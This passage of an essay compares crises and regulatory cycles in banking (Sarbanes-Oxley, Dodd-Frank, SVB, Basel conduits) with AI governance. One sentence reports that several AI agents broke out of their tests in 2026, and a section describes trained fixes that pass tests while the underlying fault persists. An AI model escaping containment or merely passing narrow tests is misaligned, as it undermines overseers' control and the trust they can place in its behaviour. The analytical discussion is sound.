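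Romano's clearest example of a hasty remedy is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting scandals at several large companies. It required independent audit committees and limited the other services that auditors could sell to their clients. Campaigners had wanted such measures for some time, but there was little evidence that they prevented bad audits. Romano cites research suggesting that the reforms did nothing to help financial firms withstand the crisis that began five years later. Dodd-Frank is a weaker example because it left many details to regulators, but Romano thinks Congress did this partly to avoid blame. By her count, the law required 400 new rules, and regulators had missed 104 deadlines by its first anniversary. *Empirical Foundations of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (Romano, 2024) describes the result as a ratchet, with each new law added on top of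 the old ones.

Congress does sometimes loosen rules, however, as it did for the S&Ls. Dan Awrey and Kathryn Judge, also law professors, raise another objection in *Why Financial Regulation Keeps Falling Short*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Many of the most disputed reforms after 2008, they point out, came from expert bodies that were less political than Congress and took more time, yet those reforms had surprising effects too. Rules that sent derivatives through central clearing houses made the market more transparent, but they also concentrated risk in the clearing houses. Awrey and Judge blame the difficulty of understanding a system that changes in response to its own rules. If they are right, waiting until everyone agrees about the causes would help less than Romano hopes.

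### The long quiet

American banking was unusually calm from the later 1930s until the S&L crisis, which is awkward for both critics. Congress wrote the 1933 law in the middle of a crisis and, if Seabright is right, from a partly mistaken diagnosis, yet roughly fifty years of stability followed. Seabright's article compared the financial rules to the Maginot Line, and one reader replied that the real fortifications had failed their only test while the financial rules had worked for decades. In Marginal Revolution's *Views I toy with but do not (yet?) hold* (2010), the economist Tyler Cowen regards the frequent panics of the nineteenth century as normal and thinks the calm needs explaining.

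The rules probably account for some of the drop in bank failures, but it is hard to say how much. Many of the weakest banks had already failed by 1934, so failures would have dropped anyway. The post-war economy also grew quickly. Some of the rules protected banks by limiting competition, such as a cap on the interest they could pay depositors. The cap made profits steadier, which gave bankers more to lose by taking risks, but it hurt banks when inflation rose and savers moved their money to funds that paid more.

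We can learn more by comparing places that had different rules when the same shock arrived. Barr cites research on the Depression that found lower bank failure rates in states with tougher rules, such as higher capital requirements. This is better evidence than a quiet period alone, because all the states went through the same slump. It supports capital requirements but offers little evidence on deposit insurance.

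### Does recurrence mean failure to learn?

Calomiris and Jaremski studied ten financial crises, from Rome in AD 33 to the American and Spanish crises of 2008, and asked why people don't learn to avoid them. One reason they give is that the people who take the risks, sometimes in secret, often gain from them even if the public loses. Another is that new markets carry risks that nobody can know beforehand. An investor in 1924, for example, could not work out what Florida land was worth just by thinking about it. Finally, societies may benefit from risks that sometimes end badly. Britain and France experimented with new kinds of shares, public debt and banks in the eighteenth century because they needed money to compete with other powers. Each suffered a crash, but Britain also gained lasting ways to borrow.

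The final reason implies that a country could understand its crises perfectly and still have some. The first two are less comforting, because they mean that people may know what is wrong and profit from leaving it alone. Calomiris also argues, in *Banking Crises Yesterday and Today*, that banking crises result from government rules that invite risk, and are not an inevitable product of human nature or of the way banks work. If he is right, a country could avoid some recurring crises by choosing different rules.

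It is better to ask how often crises happen and how bad they are than to ask only whether they recur. If f is the yearly chance of a crisis and L is the share of a year's output that it costs, the expected loss each year is f × L. If a crisis comes once in 40 years and costs 32 per cent of a year's output, the expected loss is 0.8 per cent of output a year. A rule that halved the frequency would be worth up to 0.4 per cent of output a year. A sensible government would reject the rule if it discouraged enough useful loans to reduce output by more than that.

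The figure of 32 per cent is roughly the median loss for rich countries in Laeven and Valencia's *Systemic Banking Crises Database* (2026). They count a crisis as systemic when a country's banking system shows serious distress and the government intervenes on a large scale, usually with at least three of six measures, such as nationalising major banks or guaranteeing their debts. They find 164 crises worldwide between 1970 and 2025, including borderline cases, about three a year.

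| | High-income countries | Low- and middle-income countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median direct cost to the government, as a share of GDP | 6.7% | 7.5% |
| Median output loss over four years, as a share of one year's trend GDP | 31.75% | 10.8% |
| Median peak share of loans in trouble | about 11% | 30% |

Some of the lost output has other causes, since crises often coincide with other shocks. Crises in rich countries seem to have done more economic damage, possibly because their financial systems are larger. Linda Yueh, writing for the Economics Observatory, found similar damage in 18 post-war banking crises. Output fell by 9 per cent, unemployment rose by seven percentage points over four years, and share prices fell by an average of 55 per cent.

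The number of crises has not declined steadily. Crises came in waves, for example in Latin America in the early 1980s, in Asia in the late 1990s and across rich countries in 2008. There were few in the mid-2000s, just before the worst wave, so a quiet decade is poor evidence that regulators have solved the problem. Since 2019 only Vietnam in 2022 and Sri Lanka in 2023 have joined the list, both as borderline cases. Laeven and Valencia partly credit the reforms after 2008, but governments and central banks also gave the economy huge support during the pandemic, and the two effects are hard to separate.

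The number of crises counted also depends on the thresholds used. Credit Suisse, which held 14.2 per cent of Swiss banking assets, failed in 2023. Laeven and Valencia do not count this as a systemic crisis, partly because the central bank's emergency lending came to 4.5 per cent of the banking system's liabilities, below their threshold of 5 per cent. They say they set the thresholds by judgement. A slightly lower threshold would not necessarily have made this a systemic crisis, since other conditions also apply, but the count partly measures how quickly governments step in.

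### Are banks safer since 2008?

Officials cited banks' capital as evidence that the reforms had worked. By 2016 the largest British banks faced capital requirements ten times higher than before the crisis, according to Mark Carney, the governor of the Bank of England. In *Understanding Bank Risk through Market Measures*, Sarin and Summers (2016) checked this claim against the prices investors were paying. Other writers cite the earlier confidence of Summers, a former Treasury Secretary, as a warning.

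Their test relies on a simple relationship. If a bank's debt is safe, the volatility of its shares equals the volatility of its assets multiplied by the ratio of assets to owners' money:

σ(shares) = σ(assets) × (assets ÷ owners' money)

If a bank's assets are worth 20 times its capital (the owners' money) and their value varies by 1.5 per cent a year, its shares should vary by 30 per cent. If the bank doubles its capital, so that its assets are worth 10 times its capital, its shares should vary by only 15 per cent. So if banks had become safer in this way, their shares should have become less volatile.

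Sarin and Summers (2016) found in *Have Big Banks Gotten Safer?* that big banks' shares had not become less volatile since the crisis and may have become more so. They also looked at credit default swaps, which insure a lender against a borrower's default. For large banks outside the United States, the average price of these swaps rose from about 14 dollars a year for each 10,000 dollars of debt before the crisis to about 112 dollars in 2015. Part of the rise may be a correction, because markets had probably underestimated the danger before the crisis. But Sarin and Summers think the main explanation is that banks had become less profitable. Investors value a bank partly for its future profits, and when that value falls, a smaller loss can ruin the bank.

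Official capital figures did not show how weak some banks were. Lehman Brothers reported a capital ratio of 11.6 per cent shortly before its bankruptcy, well above the 8.4 per cent average of the six biggest American banks before the crisis. According to Calomiris, Citigroup had a ratio of 12 per cent in December 2008, while investors valued its shares at less than 2 per cent of its assets.

The think tank article *Larry Summers Makes the Case for Higher Capital Requirements*, from Roosevelt Forward, replied that one of the measures was improving. Beta, which measures how strongly a share moves with the whole market, had been falling since 2013 at four large American banks and was below its 1990s level. But Awrey and Judge reported that nearly a decade after Dodd-Frank, SRISK, an index of how much capital financial firms would lack in a severe market fall, was at its highest in 20 years.

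Sarin and Summers do not think the higher capital requirements were a mistake, and suspect that markets would have been even more volatile without them. The reforms probably made banks safer than they would otherwise have been, but by less than the official ratios suggest. Judged by the definition of a lesson learned, 2008 produced a set of rules, but economists still dispute the diagnosis and there is only partial evidence that the rules work.

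### Warnings before 2007

Regulators could also have learned from near misses. In 1998 Brooksley Born chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an American regulator of derivatives. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a borrower's default. Many firms traded these privately, so no regulator could see who owed what to whom. In a paper published that May, her agency asked whether this market needed rules. The heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC publicly opposed her, arguing that even raising the question could unsettle existing contracts.

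Four months later, Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with two Nobel laureates among its partners, nearly collapsed. It had borrowed more than 25 dollars for every dollar of its investors' money and held derivatives with a face value of over a trillion dollars. After Russia defaulted on its debts that August, prices moved against nearly all of the fund's bets at once. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared that a sudden failure would force sales across many markets. The bank brought together the fund's main creditors, and 14 of them put in about $3.6 billion to wind it down slowly.

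This was a warning shot, a failure small enough to survive that reveals a larger danger. It showed that a single firm could borrow enormous sums through contracts that even its creditors could not fully see. But Congress temporarily barred Born's agency from writing new rules for the market, and she left in 1999. Barr notes that the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 then exempted private derivatives from almost all oversight.

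Officials may have learned so little from the warning for several reasons. The rescue used no public money and the wider economy kept growing, so they could conclude that private firms were able to fix their own mistakes. They could also blame only the excess of one hedge fund and the carelessness of the banks that lent to it. A broader diagnosis would have required the most senior officials to accept that Born had been right to ask her question a few months earlier. A near miss also does not show how bad the full disaster would have been, so people who expected little harm could keep expecting it.

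Listening to Born might have made the 2008 crisis less severe, but it would not necessarily have prevented it. Her agency asked questions in its paper and did not propose finished rules. Better records of derivatives might have shown how much the insurer AIG had promised to pay if mortgage securities failed, which would have made the crisis easier to see coming. They would not have stopped the housing boom or made short-term funding stable.

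### Whether a fix removes the cause

Developers repairing an AI system may likewise remove a symptom and leave its cause. Suppose a fault in training can lead a system to misbehave in ten kinds of situation, and testers have noticed two. The developers train the system until it behaves well in those two, then write tests based on them. The system passes every test but can still misbehave in the other eight.

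The 1933 law was in a similar position. Insured savers stopped running on their banks, as Congress had wanted, and every later check on small savers would have confirmed that the fix worked. The weakness appeared in a kind of funding that those checks did not cover.

The same doubt applies to OpenAI's repair of its model for long-running tasks, which relied partly on new tests modelled on the incidents. Developers can reduce the doubt by setting aside some kinds of situation before they design a fix. If the fix also improves behaviour in those situations, it has probably addressed a cause deeper than the incidents. If behaviour improves only in situations like the ones they trained on, they have most likely treated a symptom. This check is quicker than the one bank regulators had after 1933, who had to wait decades to see professional lenders run. But developers can set aside only situations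 they have thought of. A careful legislator in 1933 could have asked how deposit insurance would work in a larger town or a worse recession, but would have had little reason to ask about trillions of dollars in overnight loans between companies, because that market barely existed.

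## How lessons are lost between crises

A country can draw a sound lesson from a crisis, write it into law and still lose it. In the regulatory cycle, governments tighten rules after a crisis, then loosen or neglect them as it recedes. In his history of American crises, Barr says the cycle recurs partly because people have short memories, especially for experiences they would like to forget. He also points to banks, which lobby hard to weaken rules and succeed more often when the last crisis seems far away.

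Lessons can be lost through forgetting, lobbying or a rational change of belief. These causes are different, though they often operate together. A lobbyist may remember the crisis well and want the rule gone because it costs his client money. A rational observer with nothing to gain can remember everything and still think the danger is smaller after forty quiet years than he did at the start. Better history teaching might help with forgetting, but it would do little about lobbying.

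| Cause | What changes | What we would expect to see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forgetting | What people know about past crises | Support for the rules fades everywhere as people who lived through the crisis retire |
| Organised interests | Who takes part in the argument | Rules that cost well-organised firms the most go first, and go faster where lobbyists have fewer people to persuade |
| Rational updating | The estimate of danger | Support declines slowly in quiet years and jumps after a new crisis |

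### Coffee's regulatory sine curve

The law professor John Coffee, in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, explains how organised interests undo rules. He builds on the economist Mancur Olson's theory that small groups with a lot at stake organise better than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a rule costs 20 banks $50 million each per year and saves 100 million households $20 each. The rule saves $2 billion and costs $1 billion, so it is worth having. But each bank would willingly spend $5 million on lobbyists to remove it, and hardly any household would give up an afternoon to defend $20.

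Investors and depositors are normally in the households' position, so the industry usually wins. After a crisis, public anger makes it worthwhile for a "political entrepreneur", such as an ambitious legislator, to organise people who would not organise themselves, and Congress passes a strong law. Then the anger subsides and the industry regains its advantage. Regulators write weak rules under the law and enforce them half-heartedly, and Congress eventually cuts back the law. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve".

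He thinks the danger of a systemic crisis is especially hard to keep on the agenda because no group naturally campaigns on it. Pension funds and unions will fight to protect investors from fraud, but they may side with the banks against limits on risky lending, because those limits may also mean less credit and fewer jobs.

Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, traces the cycle back to 1720, when shares in Britain's South Sea Company collapsed and Parliament banned new joint-stock companies without a royal charter. The ban lasted until railways needed to raise huge sums. The American laws of the 1930s survived largely untouched for about fifty years, but Dodd-Frank, by his estimate, did so for a few years at most. One reason is that the public only vaguely understood who was to blame for 2008. After Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, nobody could have asked Congress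 to repeal the regulation of mutual funds, but few voters cared about the exact size at which a bank should face stricter rules.

His clearest example is bankers' pay. Citigroup lost $27.7 billion in 2008 and still set aside $5.33 billion for bonuses. Section 956 of Dodd-Frank told regulators to curb pay that encouraged dangerous risks. Under the draft rules of 2011, each large bank's board would have decided which employees below the top executives could cause a serious loss, and banks had a reason to name very few. Regulators proposed a new draft in 2016 that was tougher in some respects, but they adopted neither, and the next administration shelved the project.

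Forgetting cannot explain this case well, because the regulators and bankers who argued over the 2011 draft had lived through 2008. Coffee's comparison with Europe also suggests that lobbying is the better explanation. Memories fade on both sides of the Atlantic, but in 2018 he could find no comparable retreat in the European Union. A single American party can control Congress and the presidency, so lobbyists have to win over only one set of leaders. No party spans the whole EU, and a lobbyist who persuades the French government must still persuade Brussels. Coffee concedes, though, that Europe had probably done less after 2008 and so had less to undo.

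In *Ideas, Learning, and Reputation*, the political scientist Walter James gives more weight to regulators' beliefs. He interviewed 17 officials and compared American rules for banks with those for asset managers, the firms that invest other people's money. Bank rules were strict until 2017 and then loosened. James attributes this mainly to new officials and changed views inside the agencies, as people who saw finance as inherently unstable gave way to people who thought markets mostly correct themselves. Lower public attention then made it easier for industry groups and sympathetic politicians to push for looser rules.

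The regulation of asset managers doesn't fit a simple version of Coffee's sine-curve theory. Their rules were lax just after the crisis and became moderately strict from 2015, when public anger had already cooled. The effects of beliefs and lobbying are hard to separate, though, because an industry can influence which officials a government appoints.

### When rollback corrects a mistake

Critics of laws passed after a crash call them "bubble laws" or "quack corporate governance". They see the later retreat as the useful part of the cycle, because legislators remove what they enacted in haste. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation* (2013) describes Romano's proposal to build this into the law. Crisis legislation would carry a sunset clause, so it would expire unless legislators renewed it, and a review would come before their decision.

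Coffee accepts part of the criticism. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act led to an audit of companies' internal controls that was too expensive for small firms, and Congress exempted many of them in 2012. He also thinks that Dodd-Frank set its threshold for strict supervision too low, at $50 billion of assets. He expects flaws like these to disappear quickly once the industry has regained its influence, but he worries that useful rules will disappear with them.

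Romano and Coffee also disagree about the facts. Romano thinks crisis laws only pile up, which would rule out Coffee's sine curve. She argues in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* that American checks and balances protect whatever is already in force. Both can be partly right, because a law can stay on the books while regulators weaken the rules that give it effect. Section 956, for example, is still law but has no rules under it.

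To tell a correction from a retreat, we can ask whether anyone had evidence of how the rule worked before removing it. Companies had done the internal-control audits and knew what they cost, but nobody had applied the pay rules, so experience could not have shown that they were a mistake. Sunset clauses would set a date for reviewing the evidence, but if Coffee is right, they would also schedule the vote for a time when the public is paying little attention and the industry is well prepared.

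### What a rational observer concludes from quiet years

The remaining cause can operate even if voters remember past crises and lobbyists have no influence. Suppose an observer thinks the yearly risk of a crisis is about 5 per cent, and holds this view as firmly as if she had seen one crisis in twenty years. Statisticians write this as a Beta(1, 19) prior, which describes her uncertainty about the risk. Each crisis year adds one to the first number and each quiet year adds one to the second. Her estimate of the risk is the first number divided by the sum of both.

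| | Crises counted | Quiet years counted | Estimated yearly risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 1 | 19 | 1/20 = 5% |
| After 50 quiet years | 1 | 69 | 1/70 = 1.4% |
| After a crisis in the next year | 2 | 69 | 2/71 = 2.8% |

She has made no error so far. But her estimate falls slowly in quiet years and doubles after one bad year, so a government that followed it would loosen its rules gradually and tighten them abruptly. After the bad year, her estimate would take another 69 quiet years to return to 1.4 per cent.

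We can use this to check how much of the real cycle is rational. Congress cut back Dodd-Frank in 2018, eight years after passing it. Eight quiet years would lower her estimate only from 2.8 per cent to 2.5 per cent, a weak reason to change the rules. Someone less sure of their starting estimate would lower it faster, but the speed of the American retreat probably owes more to lobbying, changed beliefs or the correction of real mistakes.

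The larger problem is that her 1.4 per cent describes years in which the rules were in force. Compare two possible worlds. In a sturdy world, the yearly risk is 1 per cent with or without the rules. In a fragile world, it is 5 per cent without the rules and 1 per cent with them. In both worlds, the chance of fifty quiet years under the rules is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61 per cent.

The quiet is equally likely in both worlds, so it gives her no evidence about which one she lives in. If she thought the two equally likely at the start, she should still think so fifty years later. Keeping the rules then means a risk of 1 per cent, and repealing them means an average risk of 3 per cent. If she estimates the risk at 1.4 per cent from the record and repeals the rules because that is so small, she is relying on an estimate that no longer applies once the rules are gone.

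If she repealed the rules, she would eventually learn which world she is in, but slowly. Starting from even odds, she would need about 27 quiet years without the rules to reach three to one in favour of the sturdy world. Until then, she has to rely on other evidence, such as comparisons between states with different rules.

In 2009 the economist Joshua Aizenman published a model of under- and over-regulation in which people revise their estimate of the danger over time. In a summary for general readers, Aizenman calls it a paradox that the better a regulator performs, the lower the demand for its services. Nobody knows which people a regulator saved from a crisis that did not happen, but everyone can see what the rules cost. A long calm therefore leads to too little regulation, then a calamity, then too much regulation. Coffee argues that the public loses because it is badly organised, but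 in Aizenman's model even a well-organised public could give up rules that were protecting it.

### Silicon Valley Bank

The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in March 2023 is the best recent case for testing these explanations, because people still disagree about which one fits. In May 2018 Congress passed a law raising, in stages, the size at which a bank automatically faced the strictest rules from $50 billion of assets to $250 billion. The Federal Reserve could still apply those rules to individual banks above $100 billion. In 2019, under Randal Quarles, its vice chair for supervision, the Fed "tailored" its own rules, easing requirements for many large banks.

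Coffee estimated in 2018 that the new law exempted about two dozen banks. He thought none of them could do as much damage as Lehman Brothers had, but warned that banks of this size needed more supervision. His example was Countrywide, the largest American lender of risky subprime mortgages before 2008, which would have fallen in the newly exempt range. SVB stayed within that range as it grew rapidly from 2019 to 2021.

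The bank's customers were mostly technology companies backed by venture capital, and it put much of their money into long-term securities. When interest rates rise, old securities lose value because new ones pay more. For example, a ten-year bond that pays 1.5 per cent a year is worth about 80 per cent of its face value if the market rate rises to 4 per cent. Accounting rules let a bank keep such a bond on its books at close to its original value if it intends to hold the bond until it matures. A bank can therefore look healthy while its losses are larger than its capital, as long as it never has to sell.

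SVB did have to sell its securities. According to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*, its unrealised losses exceeded its capital, and 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a loss of $1.8 billion from selling securities and tried to raise new capital. The run began the next day, and the bank could not meet the withdrawals by borrowing from the Federal Reserve because it had not made the practical preparations. The panic spread to Signature Bank and First Republic Bank.

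Supervisors had seen this kind of loss in the 1980s, when rising interest rates ruined many savings and loan associations. The Federal Reserve's examiners knew about the danger in general and had seen signs of it at this bank since 2020 but did not act in time, so forgetting alone does not explain the failure.

### The dispute over the 2018 changes

Barr, who had replaced Quarles, published the Federal Reserve's own review seven weeks after the collapse. The review criticised the bank's managers and its supervisors. According to a summary by Finadium, a finance consultancy, it also concluded that the tailoring and a shift in the stance of supervisory policy had impeded effective supervision. Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight* reports that Barr also wrote that the failure had systemic consequences the tailoring framework had not contemplated.

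His successor Michelle Bowman hired the consulting firm Starling to look again. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* explains that internal staff had done the earlier review quickly and within a limited scope. On 18 September 2026 Bowman announced Starling's initial findings that staff knew or should have known about SVB's main vulnerabilities by March 2022, and that neither the 2018 framework nor any directive from Quarles had caused the delay. Starling blamed confusion about who could make decisions and a long-standing "culture of risk aversion", in which staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain of being right. NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) adds that Quarles had left in October 2021, before the problems became most apparent.

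Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, replied that the review appeared to "rewrite history". In a July letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), she had noted that three government reviews already existed, two of which named the deregulation as a contributing factor. She also objected that Quarles had chaired a recent Starling report on bank supervision and that Bowman had voted for the 2019 changes.

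Bowman has a stake in the answer, but so did Barr, who was in charge when the bank failed and whose review partly blamed his predecessor's policies. The evidence for the new findings is still thin. The Federal Reserve has not released the full report, and *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the preliminary version as an assessment of the three earlier reviews.

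Starling and Barr are partly answering different questions. Starling asked why supervisors were slow. Even if timid staff were the whole reason, the 2018 law could still have left SVB weaker, because it reduced the capital and liquidity requirements for a bank of that size. To defend the law, someone would have to show that the old requirements would not have made much difference, and there is some support for that. The Federal Reserve's severe stress-test scenario for 2022 assumed that interest rates would fall, so a test that year might have missed SVB's main problem. Barr also conceded in his review that tougher requirements might not have saved the bank.

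The 2018 changes probably made the failure more likely, but nobody has shown that they were decisive. The changes did not depend on officials forgetting anything. Congress raised the threshold fivefold on the argument, which even Coffee accepted, that it was too low.

### Bank rules after the failure

The push for stricter rules faded faster after SVB's failure than after 2008. In July 2023 American regulators proposed raising capital requirements at large banks by about 16 per cent overall. The plan would have made banks with over $100 billion of assets count more of their unrealised losses against their capital, directly addressing SVB's weakness. The industry campaigned against it, including through television advertisements. Barr announced a version with much smaller increases in September 2024, but regulators adopted neither. In November 2025 they reduced a leverage requirement, which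 sets capital as a share of total assets, for the largest banks.

Bowman's changes to supervision since then have both advantages and drawbacks. Yeni Şafak's *Fed vice chair blames 'culture of risk aversion' for SVB collapse* reports that examination teams now have to send monthly reports to senior supervisors, so that they can raise concerns without fear of reprisal. New operating principles also tell examiners to concentrate on significant threats. These measures would help if examiners were too timid, but they would help less if SVB was weak because its requirements were too low. According to Dünya's *Fed Başkan Yardımcısından SBV itirafı*, Bowman also said in September 2026 that the Federal Reserve would soon consider a plan to make stress tests more transparent and predictable. Banks that know the test in advance could plan better, but they could also prepare for the test instead of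 for a real crisis.

So the United States drew two different lessons from one failure within three and a half years, and the second came with a change of officials. This fits James's explanation better than the idea that the first lesson was forgotten.

### Whether AI shows the same pattern

AI has not had a crisis comparable to those of 1933 or 2008, so its rules and commitments cannot yet have gone through a full cycle, but some have already weakened.

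In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. His party had promised this in its 2024 platform, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation. The order was less than fifteen months old and no disaster had prompted it, so fading memory explains little of its repeal. Voters had elected a government with a different opinion, and the firms that stood to gain had lobbied for lighter rules.

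In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy in which it pledged to pause the development of more capable systems if its safeguards were not adequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge and relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company will no longer pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

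Competition explains this change better than forgetting or a lower estimate of danger. Anthropic was still warning about advanced AI when it dropped the pledge. A company that stops alone gives up its position, and the danger may hardly fall if its rivals carry on. Bankers faced the same pressure before 2008. Coffee recalls Charles Prince, the head of Citigroup, saying in 2007 that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". But Anthropic wrote its own rule, so it could change it without lobbyists or a vote in Congress. A voluntary pledge can disappear faster than a law, and Section 956 shows that even a law may not produce a working rule.

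A company's actions can also differ from its pledges. After several AI agents broke out of their tests in the summer of 2026, Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, though no pledge required it. As in finance, the caution was a response to a failure, and it is too soon to tell how long it will last.

State legislators have moved in the opposite direction. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). Coffee's theory does not predict this, because legislators acted against a wealthy industry without a disaster to organise the public. The wide attention AI receives may have the same effect as a crisis. In that case, his theory would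 predict that these laws will weaken when attention moves elsewhere, and that regulators will start by softening the details of enforcement.

Rational updating may be the greater danger for AI, because it does not depend on lobbying or politics. Suppose a developer puts the risk of a serious failure at 5 per cent for each new system, with the same Beta(1, 19) prior, and then releases twenty systems safely. Its estimate falls to 1 in 40, or 2.5 per cent, but that estimate is sound only if the next system resembles the last twenty. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 at first and later concluded that it had been too cautious, which was a reasonable lesson about GPT-2. But a good record could mislead developers about the next system, because it comes from less capable systems released with safeguards that developers may now regard as unnecessary.

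## How new products and trained systems get round rules

A rule can stop working while still in force because firms rearrange their business so that it no longer applies to them. Economists call this regulatory arbitrage when the risk of the activity remains.

Suppose a bank has made $100 million of ordinary loans to companies and has to hold capital against them. If it sold the loans outright to a pension fund, it would rightly need no capital for them, because the pension fund would bear any losses. If it kept the loans but reported them to its supervisors as government bonds, it would be committing fraud. It could also move the loans to a separate company it has set up, and promise to buy them back at full price if that company runs out of money. The bank would then have broken no law and might need hardly any capital, but it would still lose money if the borrowers defaulted.

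| What the bank does | Does it obey the rules? | Who loses if the borrowers default? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sells the loans outright (honest innovation) | Yes | The buyer |
| Moves the loans to its own vehicle and promises to buy them back (regulatory arbitrage) | Yes | The bank |
| Reports the loans as government bonds (law-breaking) | No | The bank |

It is easier to tell honest innovation from arbitrage by finding out who bears the loss than by judging motives, because a new product often has several purposes and firms seldom record which one mattered most.

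### Eight million dollars or less than one

Bank supervisors from the leading economies agreed the first Basel accord in 1988. It required banks to hold capital of at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets. Each type of asset had a weight, which was 100 per cent for an ordinary company loan and lower for assets that the supervisors thought safer. The requirement was

capital = 8% × risk weight × amount,

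so $100 million of company loans needed $8 million. If the bank had moved the loans to a vehicle and only promised it a short-term credit line, regulators multiplied the result by a conversion factor, the share of the promise that counted. In July 2004 American regulators set this factor at 10 per cent, which gives

8% × 10% × 100% × $100 million = $0.8 million.

*Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) describes how the treatment varied by place and date. The dollar amounts below are calculated from its percentages.

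| Where the loans are | Capital needed for $100 million of loans |
| --- | --- |
| On the bank's own balance sheet | $8 million |
| In a vehicle with a credit line, United States until July 2004 | None |
| In a vehicle with a credit line, United States from July 2004 | $0.8 million |
| In a vehicle with a credit line, most of Europe before the second Basel accord | None |
| In a vehicle with a credit line, Europe under that accord's standard method | $1.6 million |
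| In a vehicle with a credit line, Spain and Portugal | $8 million |

The comparison of $8 million with $0.8 million is therefore right for the United States after 2004, and the saving was even larger before then. The $1.6 million figure is based on an unchanged risk weight, but the second accord also lowered the weights of highly rated securities.

The saving greatly increased the return on the owners' capital. If the loans earn $500,000 a year after all costs, the return is 6.25 per cent on $8 million of capital and 62.5 per cent on $0.8 million. Even a manager of ordinary caution could find this attractive.

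### Who bore the losses

Before 2008, banks used vehicles called conduits to pay for long-term assets with short-term debt sold to money market funds. The assets took three to five years to pay back, while the debt, called commercial paper, usually came due within 30 days, so a conduit had to keep selling new paper to repay the old.

Regulators distinguished between two promises a bank could make to a conduit. Under a credit guarantee, the bank repaid investors whatever happened to the conduit's assets, so regulators required as much capital as if the bank owned the assets. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank repaid investors only if the assets were not in default. Regulators thought this covered a temporary shortage of cash, which seemed much less dangerous.

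The banks then chose the definition of default. Under most contracts, assets were in default only after rating agencies had downgraded them a long way, or after the share of late payments had passed a set level. Both happen slowly, and half of the outstanding paper was due within 28 days. At the first bad news, investors could refuse to buy new paper and collect their money from the bank long before the assets met the definition of default. The liquidity guarantee thus covered nearly the same losses as a credit guarantee, but required only a tenth as much capital or none.

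To test whether saving capital was the motive, Acharya and colleagues collected reports on conduits from 2001 to 2009 by the rating agency Moody's. At the start of 2007, 301 conduits had about $1.2 trillion of paper outstanding. Commercial banks, which faced the strictest capital rules, sponsored 74 per cent of this paper, and liquidity guarantees covered 61 per cent.

The researchers then compared 126 large American and European banks between 2000 and 2006. Banks with less of their owners' money relative to total assets had more commercial paper with liquidity guarantees. The link with the official capital ratio was weak and could have been chance, as we would expect if banks were using conduits to keep that ratio steady. Paper with credit guarantees, which protected investors just as well but saved no capital, had no link with the share of owners' money. Banks in Spain and Portugal, where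 conduits saved no capital, sponsored none.

This evidence is good but not conclusive, because banks short of capital may differ from others in ways the study did not measure. Guarantees can also have an innocent purpose. A bank that will bear the losses has an incentive to choose the loans carefully, and it knows more about them than a money market fund does. That could explain why banks gave guarantees, but not why they so strongly preferred the kind that needed less capital.

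On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Within a day, the extra interest that conduits had to pay on overnight paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. By December investors had cut their holdings of conduits' paper from $1.3 trillion to $833 billion. Investors with liquidity guarantees got all their money back, and only 2.5 per cent of all the paper defaulted by the end of 2008. The banks bore most of the losses. Acharya and colleagues estimated these at $68 billion to $204 billion by assuming that the assets lost 5 to 15 per cent of their value, without observing each bank's loss.

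Some banks had promised to cover larger losses than they could afford. The Dutch bank ABN Amro sponsored $68.6 billion of paper and had $31.2 billion of core capital, so a 10 per cent loss on its conduits would have cost it more than a fifth of that capital.

### Rule, avoidance, new rule

The American economist Edward Kane called the contest between regulators and firms a regulatory dialectic. Regulators impose a rule, firms find a way round it, regulators respond with a new rule, and firms start looking again. The conduits went through more than one round of this in three years.

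The energy company Enron, which had hidden debts in similar vehicles, went bankrupt in 2001. The body that writes American accounting rules began a review, and conduits stopped growing while banks waited to see what it would decide. In 2003 it told banks to put conduits on their balance sheets, but made an exception if someone else bore the conduit's expected loss. The expected loss is the chance of default multiplied by the loss if default happens. Suppose a conduit holds $100 million of assets that have a 0.2 per cent chance of defaulting and would then lose half their value. The expected loss is

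0.2% × 50% × $100 million = $100,000.

The bank could keep the conduit off its balance sheet by selling an investor a note that absorbed the first $100,000 of losses. If the assets defaulted and lost $50 million, the investor would lose $100,000 and the bank $49.9 million. Citibank restructured two conduits with about $93 billion of paper, and less than $1 billion of conduit assets stayed on its books. In July 2004 the bank regulators excluded conduits from the main capital requirement in exchange for the small charge on liquidity guarantees. Commercial banks' paper with such guarantees grew from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007.

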